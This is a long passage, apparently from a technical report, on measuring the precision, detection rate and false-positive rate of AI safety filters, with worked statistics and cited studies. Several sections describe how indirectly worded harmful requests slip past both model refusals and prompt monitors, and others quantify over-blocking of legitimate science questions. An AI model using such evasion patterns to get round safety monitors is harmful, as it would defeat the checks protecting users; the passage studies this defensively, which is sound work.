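Negative alignment values count as zero. If d is 0.05 and d₀ is 0.5, the alignment is 0.9, which is about the overall alignment Levit and colleagues report for their synthetic requests. They also generate the dimensions jointly, because choosing each one separately produces unlikely combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone.

Their work concerns requests to create and edit documents, not harmful text. A team testing an output filter would need to describe responses rather than requests, and include features such as the type of harm and how explicit it is. Even if two sets of responses match on every dimension described, they can still differ in ways that affect the filter.

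### Whether the ranking carries over

A buyer choosing between filters may need only a weaker conclusion, that the best filter on synthetic text will also be the best in use. *HateBench* and the replication by Becker and colleagues both allow a partial check, because they ran the same kinds of filter on models' statements and on people's social media posts. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

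| Filter | *HateBench*: models | *HateBench*: people | Becker and colleagues: models | Becker and colleagues: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.632 | 0.838 | 0.520 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.660 | 0.818 | 0.549 |
| Perspective API | 0.821 | 0.679 | 0.819 | 0.484 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.548 | 0.793 | 0.578 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.581 |
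| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.558 | 0.722 | 0.472 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.543 | 0.811 | 0.593 |

Every filter scored lower on people's posts than on models' statements in both studies, by 0.12 to 0.24 in the original and 0.18 to 0.34 in the replication. TweetHate ranked first throughout, but the order of the other filters was less stable. The rank correlation between the filters' order on models' statements and their order on people's posts was about 0.83 in the original study and 0.29 in the replication, where 1 means the orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

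The two studies used the same models' statements, so the correlation can't have fallen because of differences in the text. The replication used newer versions of some filters, including OpenAI's, and set new thresholds. It also appears to calculate F1 for hateful text only, while the original averages it over hateful and harmless text. A ranking that depends this much on these choices is a weak reason to buy one filter over another. The posts and the statements also differed in topic and labelling. Neither study used natural chatbot responses, and the ranking could be different again on those.

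Studies of other kinds of test have mixed results too. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares how language models rank on questions written by people and on questions written by models. The rank correlation was 0.92 when one model wrote the questions and 0.74 when another did. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tests systems that answer questions from documents. It reports that the rankings of five language models differed substantially between synthetic and human questions, and sometimes reversed.

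### Testing on production responses

The most direct test is to run the filter on a labelled sample of the deployed model's own responses. False positives are fairly easy to measure this way because harmless responses are plentiful, but detection is harder because a random sample may contain almost no harmful ones. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a study of how consistently models label conversations, deals with this by including more of the conversations that an existing system has flagged. For each category of harm, it takes 200 flagged conversations and 1,000 others, then weights the results to match production. A filter tester could do the same with responses, as long as the sample includes enough unflagged ones to reveal harm that the existing system misses.

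## When harmful text is rare

Most responses from a deployed chatbot are harmless, so an output filter with even a small false-positive rate can block more harmless responses than harmful ones. The few harmful responses it misses are hard to find among the rest.

### How many blocks are correct

With prevalence p, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the block rate is p·d + (1 − p)·f, and the correct blocks are the p·d part. Dividing that part by the whole gives

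precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The earlier filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If, as before, one response in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million responses the filter correctly blocks 950 and mistakenly blocks 9,990, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct.

If the false-positive rate were 0.05%, the filter would block about 500 harmless responses instead of 9,990, and precision would rise to about 66%. Improving detection instead would barely help, because a filter that caught all 1,000 harmful responses but still blocked 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of only 9%.

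The table gives the precision of both filters at other prevalences, with the detection rate fixed at 95%:

| Harmful responses | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 16% |

In production, where harmful text is rare, one of the two filters could be wrong in nine out of ten blocks and the other in one out of three, even though they look almost equally precise on a test set that is half harmful.

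### Why accuracy says little

If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate, because it is right about every harmless response. The filter with 95% detection and 1% false positives is only 99.0% accurate, so a buyer who compared the two by accuracy would choose the filter that never blocks anything.

The same problem arises in social media moderation, where the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, compared with 94.1% for removing nothing, but it found only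 about a third of the toxic comments.

### Misses that nobody reviews

An operator can estimate precision fairly cheaply by having people label a random sample of the responses the filter flagged. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many harmful responses the filter passed, and reviewers usually see only flagged responses.

Suppose reviewers confirm that 950 of the more precise filter's 1,450 blocks were correct. The filter's detection rate is 95% if it missed 50 harmful responses and 16% if it missed 5,000, but the reviewers would see the same 1,450 responses in either case.

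Complaints are unlikely to reveal harmful responses that the filter missed. A student may complain about a blocked biology question, but someone who wanted instructions for a weapon and got them has no reason to report it. To find misses, the operator has to store some of the responses that passed the filter and have people read them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announces that the company will keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. The company could also use a sample of this traffic to estimate misses.

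### Sampling flagged and passed responses

Take the million responses again, but suppose that the operator doesn't know how many are harmful. The filter flagged 1,450 and passed 998,550. People label a random sample from each group:

| Group | Responses | Labelled | Responses represented by each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,450 | 290 | 5 |
| Passed | 998,550 | 2,000 | About 499 |

They find 190 harmful responses in the flagged sample, so the estimated number of correct blocks is 190 × 5 = 950. If they find m harmful responses in the passed sample, the estimated number of misses is

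M = 998,550 × m / 2,000

and the estimated detection rate is 950 / (950 + M).

| Harmful responses found in the passed sample | Estimated misses | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 499 | 66% |
| 2 | 999 | 49% |

A single harmful response in the sample lowers the estimate by 34 percentage points. If the filter missed 50 harmful responses, about nine in ten samples would contain none of them and make the filter look perfect, while nearly all the rest would contain one and make it look much worse than it is. The estimated number of misses would be right on average over many samples, but no single sample of this size could give an estimate close to 50.

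A single labelling mistake can do the same damage, which is another reason to recheck every response labelled harmful.

### Intervals for very small shares

An estimate like this needs a confidence interval. If s is the share of harmful responses in a sample of n, the usual 95% interval is s ± 1.96·√(s(1 − s)/n). This interval works badly when the sample contains very few harmful responses. For one harmful response in 2,000, it runs from −0.05% to 0.15%, even though a share can't be negative.

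The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(s + z²/2n ± z·√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For one miss in 2,000 responses, the interval is 0.009% to 0.28%, or between about 90 and 2,800 misses among all the passed responses. The detection rate could therefore be from 25% to 92%. This range is slightly too narrow, because it treats the 950 correct blocks as an exact count.

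If the labellers find no harmful responses at all, the "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit. Suppose the true share is q. The chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small q gives approximately

q = 3/n

After 2,000 passed responses with no misses, the true share could still be as high as 0.15%. That would be about 1,500 misses and a detection rate of 39%. (The rule guards only against underestimating the share. The Wilson interval guards against errors in both directions, so its upper limit is a little higher, at 0.19%.)

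Medical researchers use the rule when they find no cases of a side effect in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and advises checking how thoroughly participants were monitored for side effects. Labellers who skim long responses may likewise find no filter misses because they overlooked them.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of a particular age or sex. If 60 of the 2,000 passed responses are about medicine and none of the 60 is harmful, the upper limit for medical responses is 5%.

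An operator can also use the rule to choose a sample size. To show that the filter catches at least 90% of harmful responses, the operator would have to rule out more than about 106 misses among the 998,550 passed responses. That would take a sample of about 28,000 with no harmful responses in it. A filter with a true detection rate of 95% would have only about a one-in-four chance of meeting this standard, because the sample would contain 1.4 of its misses on average.

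### Telling 0.1% from 0.05%

Suppose an operator wants to know whether one filter's rate is 0.1% and another's is 0.05%, using a separate random sample for each. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of responses in each sample is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two rates. For 0.1% and 0.05%, n is about 47,000. The samples would then contain about 47 and 23.5 cases on average, and the difference would be 2.8 times its standard error. With 5,000 responses in each sample, the expected counts would be 5 and 2.5, which chance could easily reverse.

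If the rates are flag rates, a computer can count the flags, so a sample of 47,000 responses takes little work. If they are shares of harmful responses among those the filters passed, people have to label the responses. At one minute per response, labelling each sample would take about 780 hours.

Running both filters on the same responses can save much of this work. A response that both filters flag or both pass doesn't affect the difference between their detection counts, so people need to label only the responses on which the filters disagree. These labels show which filter catches more harmful responses, but not how many both miss.

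Measuring one small rate precisely can take even more labels than comparing two. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a share to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes 95,941 randomly chosen items if the share is 0.1% and 9,508 if it is 1%.

### Looking where misses are likely

The operator can reduce the number of labels by using a second classifier to sort the passed responses. Suppose the classifier picks out the 20,000 most suspicious responses, and people label 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the remaining 978,550. If they find one harmful response, and it is in the suspicious group, it adds 20 to the estimated misses and the estimated detection rate is 98%. If it is in the other group, it adds 979 and the estimated rate is 49%.

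If 40 of the 50 misses are in the suspicious group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 158 to about 103. This helps, but the error is still about twice the number being estimated. Most of it comes from the responses that look least suspicious, because there are so many of them.

A poor second classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label a random sample from each group. But the filter's own scores may be a poor way to sort the responses, because the harmful responses it most confidently misses have the lowest scores.

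More groups can help further. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 items from each of ten groups instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Wei and colleagues recommend dividing items into equal-sized groups by score, labelling a few from each, and then labelling more from the groups whose first labels varied most. In their simulation on news comments, the best version reduced the number of labels needed by up to half.

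The method was also tested on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, where it reduced the labels needed by 15–42%. On the politics forum, moderators had removed 0.77% of comments, but about 7% of the comments still visible were personal attacks. Even if every removal was correct, the moderators had caught only about 10% of the attacks, which the removal rate alone would not have shown.

### Refusals on Claude.ai in January 2025

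In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers for prompts and responses together on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The figure covers both classifiers, so it isn't the output filter's own flag rate.

The Wilson interval is 0.24% to 0.59% if the 19 refusals are treated as a simple count out of 5,000. The sample was large enough to show that the system refused well under 1% of such conversations, but too small to show whether the rate was closer to 0.25% or 0.5%.

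An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it unusable. An improved version with the same scope, covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74%. The classifiers behind the 0.38% figure covered only chemical weapons, so the narrower scope may explain part of the later drop.

The rate was also much higher for chemistry than the average. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the two classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused. Their false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% on the harder questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Few people ask about chemistry, so these errors hardly affect the overall rate.

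### Shadow deployment and the 2026 system

In a shadow deployment, a new filter runs on live traffic, and the system records its decisions but doesn't act on them. The operator can measure the flag rate on real requests without blocking anyone by mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system reads each response together with its prompt, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Its first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges were flagged.

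A shadow deployment can't show how people would react to blocks. Someone whose question gets blocked may rephrase it several times, which could add more flags, or may give up, which would prevent later ones. If older safeguards stop a conversation, the new filter also never reads what would have come next. (A figure caption in the same paper describes the production rates as coming from the first week after deployment, when blocks could already have affected users' behaviour.)

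The 0.38% and 0.05% figures aren't directly comparable, so the fall of almost 90% isn't a reliable measure of improvement. The first is a percentage of conversations and the second is a percentage of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The classifiers also guarded different models and covered different weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison is more informative. They rebuilt the older design, with separate prompt and response classifiers, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refused 0.050%, about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused only 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run, and testers found serious weaknesses in them at a higher rate per attempt.

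### Choosing a threshold with WildChat

Before a filter reaches production, a developer can set its threshold using public conversations, without labeling them. The developer scores every conversation in a sample from WildChat and places the threshold so that 0.1% of them score above it. In a sample of 100,000, the threshold would fall just below the 100th-highest score.

This makes it possible to compare filters at the same flag rate, but the flag rate only approximates the false-positive rate. If 40 of the 100 flagged conversations were harmful, the false-positive rate would be about 0.06%. The approximation is better for a rare harm such as chemical weapons than for sexual content, which is probably much more common in WildChat.

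The sample also needs to be large. With only 5,000 conversations, the threshold would depend on the five highest-scoring ones, and the true flag rate on similar text could be from about 0.04% to 0.23%.

Production traffic can differ from WildChat too. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt older system and their first combined prompt-and-response classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. Thresholds chosen on WildChat therefore gave production refusal rates of the right order of magnitude, but two filters with equal rates on WildChat differed by a factor of almost two in production.

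Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the prompt and response classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while meeting three limits on false positives. The system could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single-turn WildChat queries, the false-positive rate itself could be at most 5%.

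### Why a low flag rate doesn't show high precision

A system that blocked one response in 2,000 at random would have a flag rate of 0.05%, the same as Cunningham and colleagues' system. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, the random system's precision would be 0.01%.

Knowing the prevalence p would at least set limits on what a block rate B can mean. The filter can't correctly block more harmful responses than there are, so precision can't exceed p/B. It also can't catch more harmful responses than it blocks, so the detection rate can't exceed B/p. For a block rate of 0.05%, the limits are:

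| Harmful responses | Highest possible precision | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 100% |

Serious attempts to build weapons are probably much rarer than one query in 10,000. If so, most of the queries the system flagged came from people with no such intention, though very few people were affected. Cunningham and colleagues don't report precision. Their evidence about detection comes from paid attackers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This shows the system was hard to get around, but it doesn't measure the detection rate for ordinary traffic.

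A filter with a low average block rate can also block some users very often. Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI's score for the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% with fallback answers to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped at least 37% of the questions. A scientist who asked similar questions would have been blocked far more often than the overall average suggests.

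Precision also depends on whether a block on legitimate but sensitive research counts as correct. Anthropic deliberately blocks dual-use biology, which is work that could help develop either a medicine or a weapon. Suppose that, out of 1,000 blocks, 10 stop people trying to cause harm, 690 stop legitimate dual-use research and 300 stop harmless homework. Precision is 70% if blocks on dual-use research also count as correct, and 1% if only blocks on malicious use do.

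Once the policy is clear, an operator needs far fewer labels to estimate precision than to estimate the detection rate. A random sample of 200 flagged responses gives a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points, however rare harmful responses are in overall traffic.

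## How the base model's refusals change the result

Harmful responses are rare partly because most base models refuse harmful requests. An output filter checks only what the base model writes, so if the model refuses reliably, the filter has few harmful responses to block. The ones that remain may also be harder to recognize.

### The same filter on two base models

Let h be the share of the model's responses that are harmful before filtering, and d the filter's detection rate on those responses. Harmful responses that the filter blocks make up h·d of all responses, and harmful responses that still reach users make up h·(1 − d).

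Suppose two chatbots receive the same 10,000 requests and use the same filter, which has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The first chatbot's base model refuses nearly every harmful request, and the second's refuses few.

| Base model | Harmful responses | Harmful stopped | Harmful shown | Harmless blocked | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses often | 10 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 1.1% |
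| Refuses rarely | 500 | 400 | 100 | 95 | 5.0% |

The filter blocks 80% of the harmful responses in both systems. With the model that refuses often, it blocks about 12 harmless responses for every harmful one. With the other model, it blocks about four harmful responses for every harmless one. As in the earlier example of refusals, the less safe system has the higher block rate, but it also benefits far more from its filter.

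An input filter reads only prompts, so its block rate doesn't depend on the base model, but the number of harmful responses it prevents does. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to each of two models, with and without the same input filter. Qwen3-VL 8B gave harmful responses to 6% of them without the filter and 0% with it. For Pixtral 12B, the share fell from 60% to 2%. The filter blocked 99 of the 100 requests to Qwen3-VL, but the model would have handled at least 93 of those safely without it.

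Counting the refusals that users see doesn't show whether the filter or the base model produced them. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by searching for the fixed notice that the filter shows when it blocks a request, then using a grader to count refusals among the remaining responses. In one comparison, two filtered systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests, so they looked about equally safe. The first system's filter had produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but the second system's filter had produced none of its 91 because it couldn't read the requests' format.

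Blocks and refusals are harder to count separately for an output filter than for an input filter, because an output filter can block a refusal that the base model has already written. An input filter blocks a request before the base model responds, so no request counts as both blocked and refused. To measure what an output filter adds, a tester has to store the base model's original responses and compare the harm users would have seen with and without the filter.

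### When protection multiplies

The failure rates of the two layers can be multiplied only if the filter's miss rate also holds for the particular responses that escape refusal. For example, if the base model gives harmful responses to 10% of harmful requests, and the filter misses 5% of those responses, 0.5% of the requests lead to harm.

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests, 900 blunt and 100 subtle. A model that never refuses answers them all. The filter catches 891 of the responses to blunt requests and 59 of the responses to subtle ones, so its detection rate is 95%. The deployed base model refuses all the blunt requests and answers all the subtle ones. If its answers resemble the test responses, the filter misses 41 of them, and harmful text gets through on 4.1% of requests. Multiplying the base model's 10% failure rate by the filter's 5% failure rate predicts 0.5%. The actual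 rate is about eight times that, although both failure rates are correct.

If the base model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 5%, the combined failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. It would be 0% if the filter caught everything the base model failed to refuse, and 5% if the base model would answer every request the filter missed.

There is good evidence that input filters and base models tend to fail on the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways that kept the intent but differed in how openly they stated it. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts.

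Karne then ran filters on the same requests, setting each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table shows how many of the indirect requests each of four text filters flagged. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. The last column shows how many of those 344 the filter passed in a version that Gemma answered.

| Filter | Flagged, of those Gemma refused | Flagged, of those Gemma answered | Passed, of 344 |
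|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

Every filter did worse on the requests where it was needed. Two graders judged at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, which counts against the objection that indirect requests are milder and Gemma may have been right to answer them.

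Adding more filters helped little. Karne also tested three monitors that read Gemma's activations, bringing the total to seven. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When all seven had to share a false-positive rate of 1%, they let through 184 of the 344 requests, more than the best filter did alone.

The likely cause is that both the base model and the filters treat open statements of harm as a sign that a request is harmful. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt requests from indirect ones, without changing the text, the filter flagged all of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. Training Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at several levels of openness raised its detection rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

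All of these monitors judged prompts. An output filter may do better, because even a politely worded request can get a response that states the harmful details openly. Karne's study didn't test this.

Monitors that read activations may also be partly detecting the base model's decision to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested such monitors on prompts to 15 models. Monitors that read the activations just before the response caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32% at the same false-alarm rate. Such a monitor could add as little as 12 percentage points to the share caught by refusals alone, because it may flag nearly everything the model already refuses.

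Even the 12-point gain may be an overestimate. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for common phrases, and some of the "answers" the monitors caught were refusals worded differently. The gain was also larger for monitors that followed the model's refusal decision more closely. A monitor that does little more than detect the model's tendency to refuse can't catch requests that don't trigger that tendency.

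### Harmful text from an unrestricted model

Waibl and colleagues designed their response set for cases where the base model's refusals fail. But an unrestricted model wrote the responses, with no refusals to overcome, so the best filters' detection rates of 94–96% may not carry over to a base model that usually refuses.

A model with refusal training can fail in less obvious ways. It may refuse part of a request and answer the rest, surround harmful details with warnings, or mistake a harmful request for an innocent one. A high detection rate on an unrestricted model's text is reasonable evidence about attacks that completely disable refusals, but much weaker evidence about partial failures.

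Filters can have the same gap in their training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that response filters can mistake the wording of a refusal for evidence of safety, because refusals in their training data are almost always labelled "unharmful".

Harmful responses from the actual base model are more suitable because they give the detection rate d that belongs in the formula. Collecting them takes more work, since a good base model may produce only a few per hundred attempts.

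### Microsoft's comparison of filter placements

Hu and colleagues, from Microsoft and the AI research company Goodfire, measured how much a filter adds to the refusals of two widely used models. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts for the test, of which GPT-4 answered 289 and GPT-5.1 answered 961. For both models, the commercial filter Azure AI Content Safety checked the prompts, the responses or both, and blocked anything it rated Medium or High.

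Multiplying the published rates by 1,250 gives these counts:

| Arrangement | Turns blocked | Harmful responses shown | Useful responses shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 46 | 1,175 |
| Prompts only | 622 | 16 | 598 |
| Responses only | 120 | 30 | 1,071 |
| Prompts and responses | 651 | 12 | 573 |
| Responses, with rewriting | 3 | 30 | 1,188 |

The table shows that harmful responses fell from 46 to 30, so the response filter's 120 blocks stopped 16 harmful responses and 104 safe ones. Useful responses also fell by 104, so all the blocked safe responses were relevant. The filter blocked 6.5 useful responses for each harmful one.

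The filter flagged 35% of harmful responses (95% confidence interval 23% to 49%). At the same threshold, it flagged 581 of the 618 harmful prompts, or 94%. A developer who tested it only on prompts would have badly overestimated how well it protects users from harmful responses.

The base models' refusals probably explain part of the gap. Of the harmful prompts, 344 (56%) were High in severity, but only 7 of the 46 harmful responses (15%) were. The models had removed most of the severe harm, leaving the filter with mainly moderate cases. Length may also explain some of the gap. The prompts averaged 19 words and the responses 205, and Hu and colleagues describe the filter as oriented towards short, prompt-like text. The study can't separate these explanations.

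Severity can't be the whole explanation, though. Hu and colleagues also report results with the filter's threshold and the definition of harm both moved to Low or to High. These counts are again derived from their published rates:

| Threshold and definition of harm | Responses blocked | Harmful stopped | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or above | 512 | 95 of 141 | 417 |
| Medium or above | 120 | 16 of 46 | 104 |
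| High only | 22 | 0 of 7 | 22 |

At the High setting, the filter blocked none of the seven most severe responses, and all 22 of its blocks were mistakes by that definition. Seven is a very small sample, but the result does not support the idea that this filter reliably catches the worst responses that refusals let through.

The filter was also more likely to miss a harmful prompt when the base model answered it harmfully. The filter missed 37 of the 618 harmful prompts. When it checked only prompts, 16 harmful responses got through. At most 9 of those had safe prompts, so at least 7 of the missed prompts led to harmful responses. The base models gave harmful responses to 37 harmful prompts in total (the same number by coincidence). The filter therefore missed at least 19% of the harmful prompts that the models answered harmfully, and at most 5% of those that they handled safely. This fits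 Karne's finding, with human labels and different models.

The evidence that the two filters fail together is weaker. The prompt filter let through 16 of the 46 harmful responses, and the response filter let through 30. If the misses were independent, about 10.4 responses would get past both. In the test, 12 did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### What counts as a lost response

Filtering prompts stopped more harm than filtering responses, but it lost 577 useful responses instead of 104. Most of that loss comes from how the study treats refusals. Only 41 of the 622 blocked prompts were safe, so at least 536 of the 577 lost responses were safe replies to harmful prompts, and many of these were presumably refusals.

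A refusal counts as useful unless it is a stock apology, and *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, which appears to analyse the same conversations, found only 19 stock apologies. The prompt filter therefore scores low on usefulness mostly because it replaces considered refusals with a standard notice. Someone who writes a hateful message may benefit from a thoughtful reply, but an operator could reasonably consider losing that reply less serious than blocking a homework question.

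The gap is much smaller for users with safe prompts. Filtering prompts blocked 41 of their turns, filtering responses blocked 26, and doing both blocked 65. Filtering responses still looks better for these users, but by 15 turns in 1,250 rather than by 473 turns.

Hu and colleagues say the best arrangement depends on the operator's ceiling for harmful exposure. Without rewriting, an operator who could accept harmful responses on 2.4% of turns would filter only responses. An operator with a ceiling between 1.28% and 2.4% would filter only prompts, and one with a ceiling between 0.96% and 1.28% would need to filter both. Hu and colleagues also warn that an agent may take a harmful action before any filter checks its final response, so filtering responses alone could be too late.

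### ToxicChat with GPT-5

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 user prompts from ToxicChat. GPT-5 wrote new responses, and the filter was the small open classifier that ToxicChat's creators had trained. Graders labelled the prompts and responses.

| Arrangement | Turns blocked | Harmful responses shown | Useful responses shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 75 | 5,416 |
| Prompts only | 726 | 16 | 4,767 |
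| Responses only | 230 | 35 | 5,233 |
| Prompts and responses | 794 | 11 | 4,704 |
| Responses, with rewriting | 28 | 35 | 5,427 |

By the same derivation, the response filter blocked 230 responses, including 40 of the 75 harmful ones, a detection rate of 53%. The other 190 were harmless, and 183 of them were relevant. The filter therefore blocked about 4.6 useful responses for each harmful one, somewhat fewer than in the Azure test.

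Eleven harmful responses got past both filters, compared with the 7.5 expected if the filters' misses were independent. The gap is larger than in the Azure test, but 75 harmful responses are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

The two tests used different prompts, GPT models and filters, so their agreement makes it more likely that their ranking of placements holds for other chatbots. But the labels are less trustworthy here, because the harm grader was built for ToxicChat's prompts and nobody checked its labels on responses. About half of the prompts also came from the data used to train the filter. Leaving those out didn't change the ranking, and the response filter stopped 15 of the remaining 37 harmful responses.

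### Rewriting instead of blocking

Rewriting flagged responses makes false positives less damaging. In the version that Hu and colleagues selected, small classifiers decide whether a flagged response should become a safe answer or a refusal that addresses the topic. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, then writes the replacement. In the Azure test, it replaced 37 of the 120 flagged responses with answers and 83 with refusals. The filter passed 117 of the 120 replacements, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant.

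The system then showed 1,188 useful responses, more than the 1,175 without a filter, because some harmful responses had become useful ones. But the number of harmful responses shown stayed at 30, because the filter had flagged none of those 30.

The usefulness score also misses some losses, because a replacement can count as safe and relevant even if the original was more helpful. Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 replacements and found that the rewritten answers averaged 248 words, down from 382, and the refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326. Some replies on subjects close to self-harm had lost information about crisis lines. In the ToxicChat test, an automatic check classified 31 of 146 supposed answers as refusals.

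### The replay of production traffic

Hu and colleagues also ran 150,454 real inputs from two days of production, where harm is much rarer, through two of the arrangements. The published rates imply these approximate counts:

| Arrangement | Turns blocked | Blocked turns with safe prompts | Harmful responses shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | 224 | 178 | 118 |
| Responses only | 172 | 140 | 120 |

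Removing the prompt filter prevented 52 blocks, 38 of them on safe prompts, and let through about two more harmful responses. If the labels are right, the prompt filter added very little protection on this traffic.

The replay doesn't show how much the response filter added, because there was no run without a filter. At most, if all 172 blocks stopped harmful responses, the filter caught 172 of 292, or 59%. The true figure was probably lower, since some blocks must have been mistakes.

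These figures depend on an automatic grader because privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations. The grader labelled only about one response in 1,250 "harmful", so a false-positive rate of 0.08% could account for all of those labels. The low number of harmful responses is more believable than any comparison between 118 and 120.

### A small model that rarely refuses

The effect of refusals is easier to see with a very different base model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, apparently the version not trained to follow instructions or refuse. The filter was Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. The test had 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words.

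One arrangement blocked every prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or above. Another blocked prompts scored at 0.9 or above, let through those below 0.3, and had Jev check the responses to the rest.

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts not answered (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Filtering prompts | 17 | 27 |
| Filtering prompts and some responses | 40 | 10 |

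Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a response as answered if it wasn't empty, got past the filter and contained none of 14 phrases typical of refusals, so an answered response was not necessarily harmful. The phrase search can miss refusals or wrongly count answers as refusals. In one case, it counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

They didn't judge all the released answers for harm, but one of them read a random sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts and found 34 harmful. If that share holds for all 527 such answers, the model gave harmful responses to about 450, or 62%, of the harmful prompts. The GPT models in the Azure test gave harmful responses to 6% of the harmful prompts they received.

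The base model's refusals affect how many harmful responses each block prevents. Jev's prompt filter made 722 blocks and reduced the number of answers to harmful prompts by 510. Perhaps 430 of those answers were harmful, so the filter made fewer than two blocks for each harmful response it stopped, compared with about 21 for the prompt filter in the Azure test. Refusals are probably the main reason for this gap, but they don't explain all of it, because the prompts and filters also differed.

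Jev had already blocked most harmful prompts, so the output filter had far fewer harmful responses to block. It checked 79 responses, without their prompts, and blocked 13. A manual review found that 7 of the 13 were harmful and 6 were safe. Without the output filter, the system would have answered 47 harmful prompts instead of 40, and left 4 safe ones unanswered instead of 10.

These results are weak evidence about how Jev would perform as the only filter. Cognetti and Krishnamachari had Jev score all 774 responses that didn't look like refusals, but they don't report results for Jev checking only responses. They also chose their best thresholds on the same prompts they used for the main comparison. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the best policy used no output filtering.

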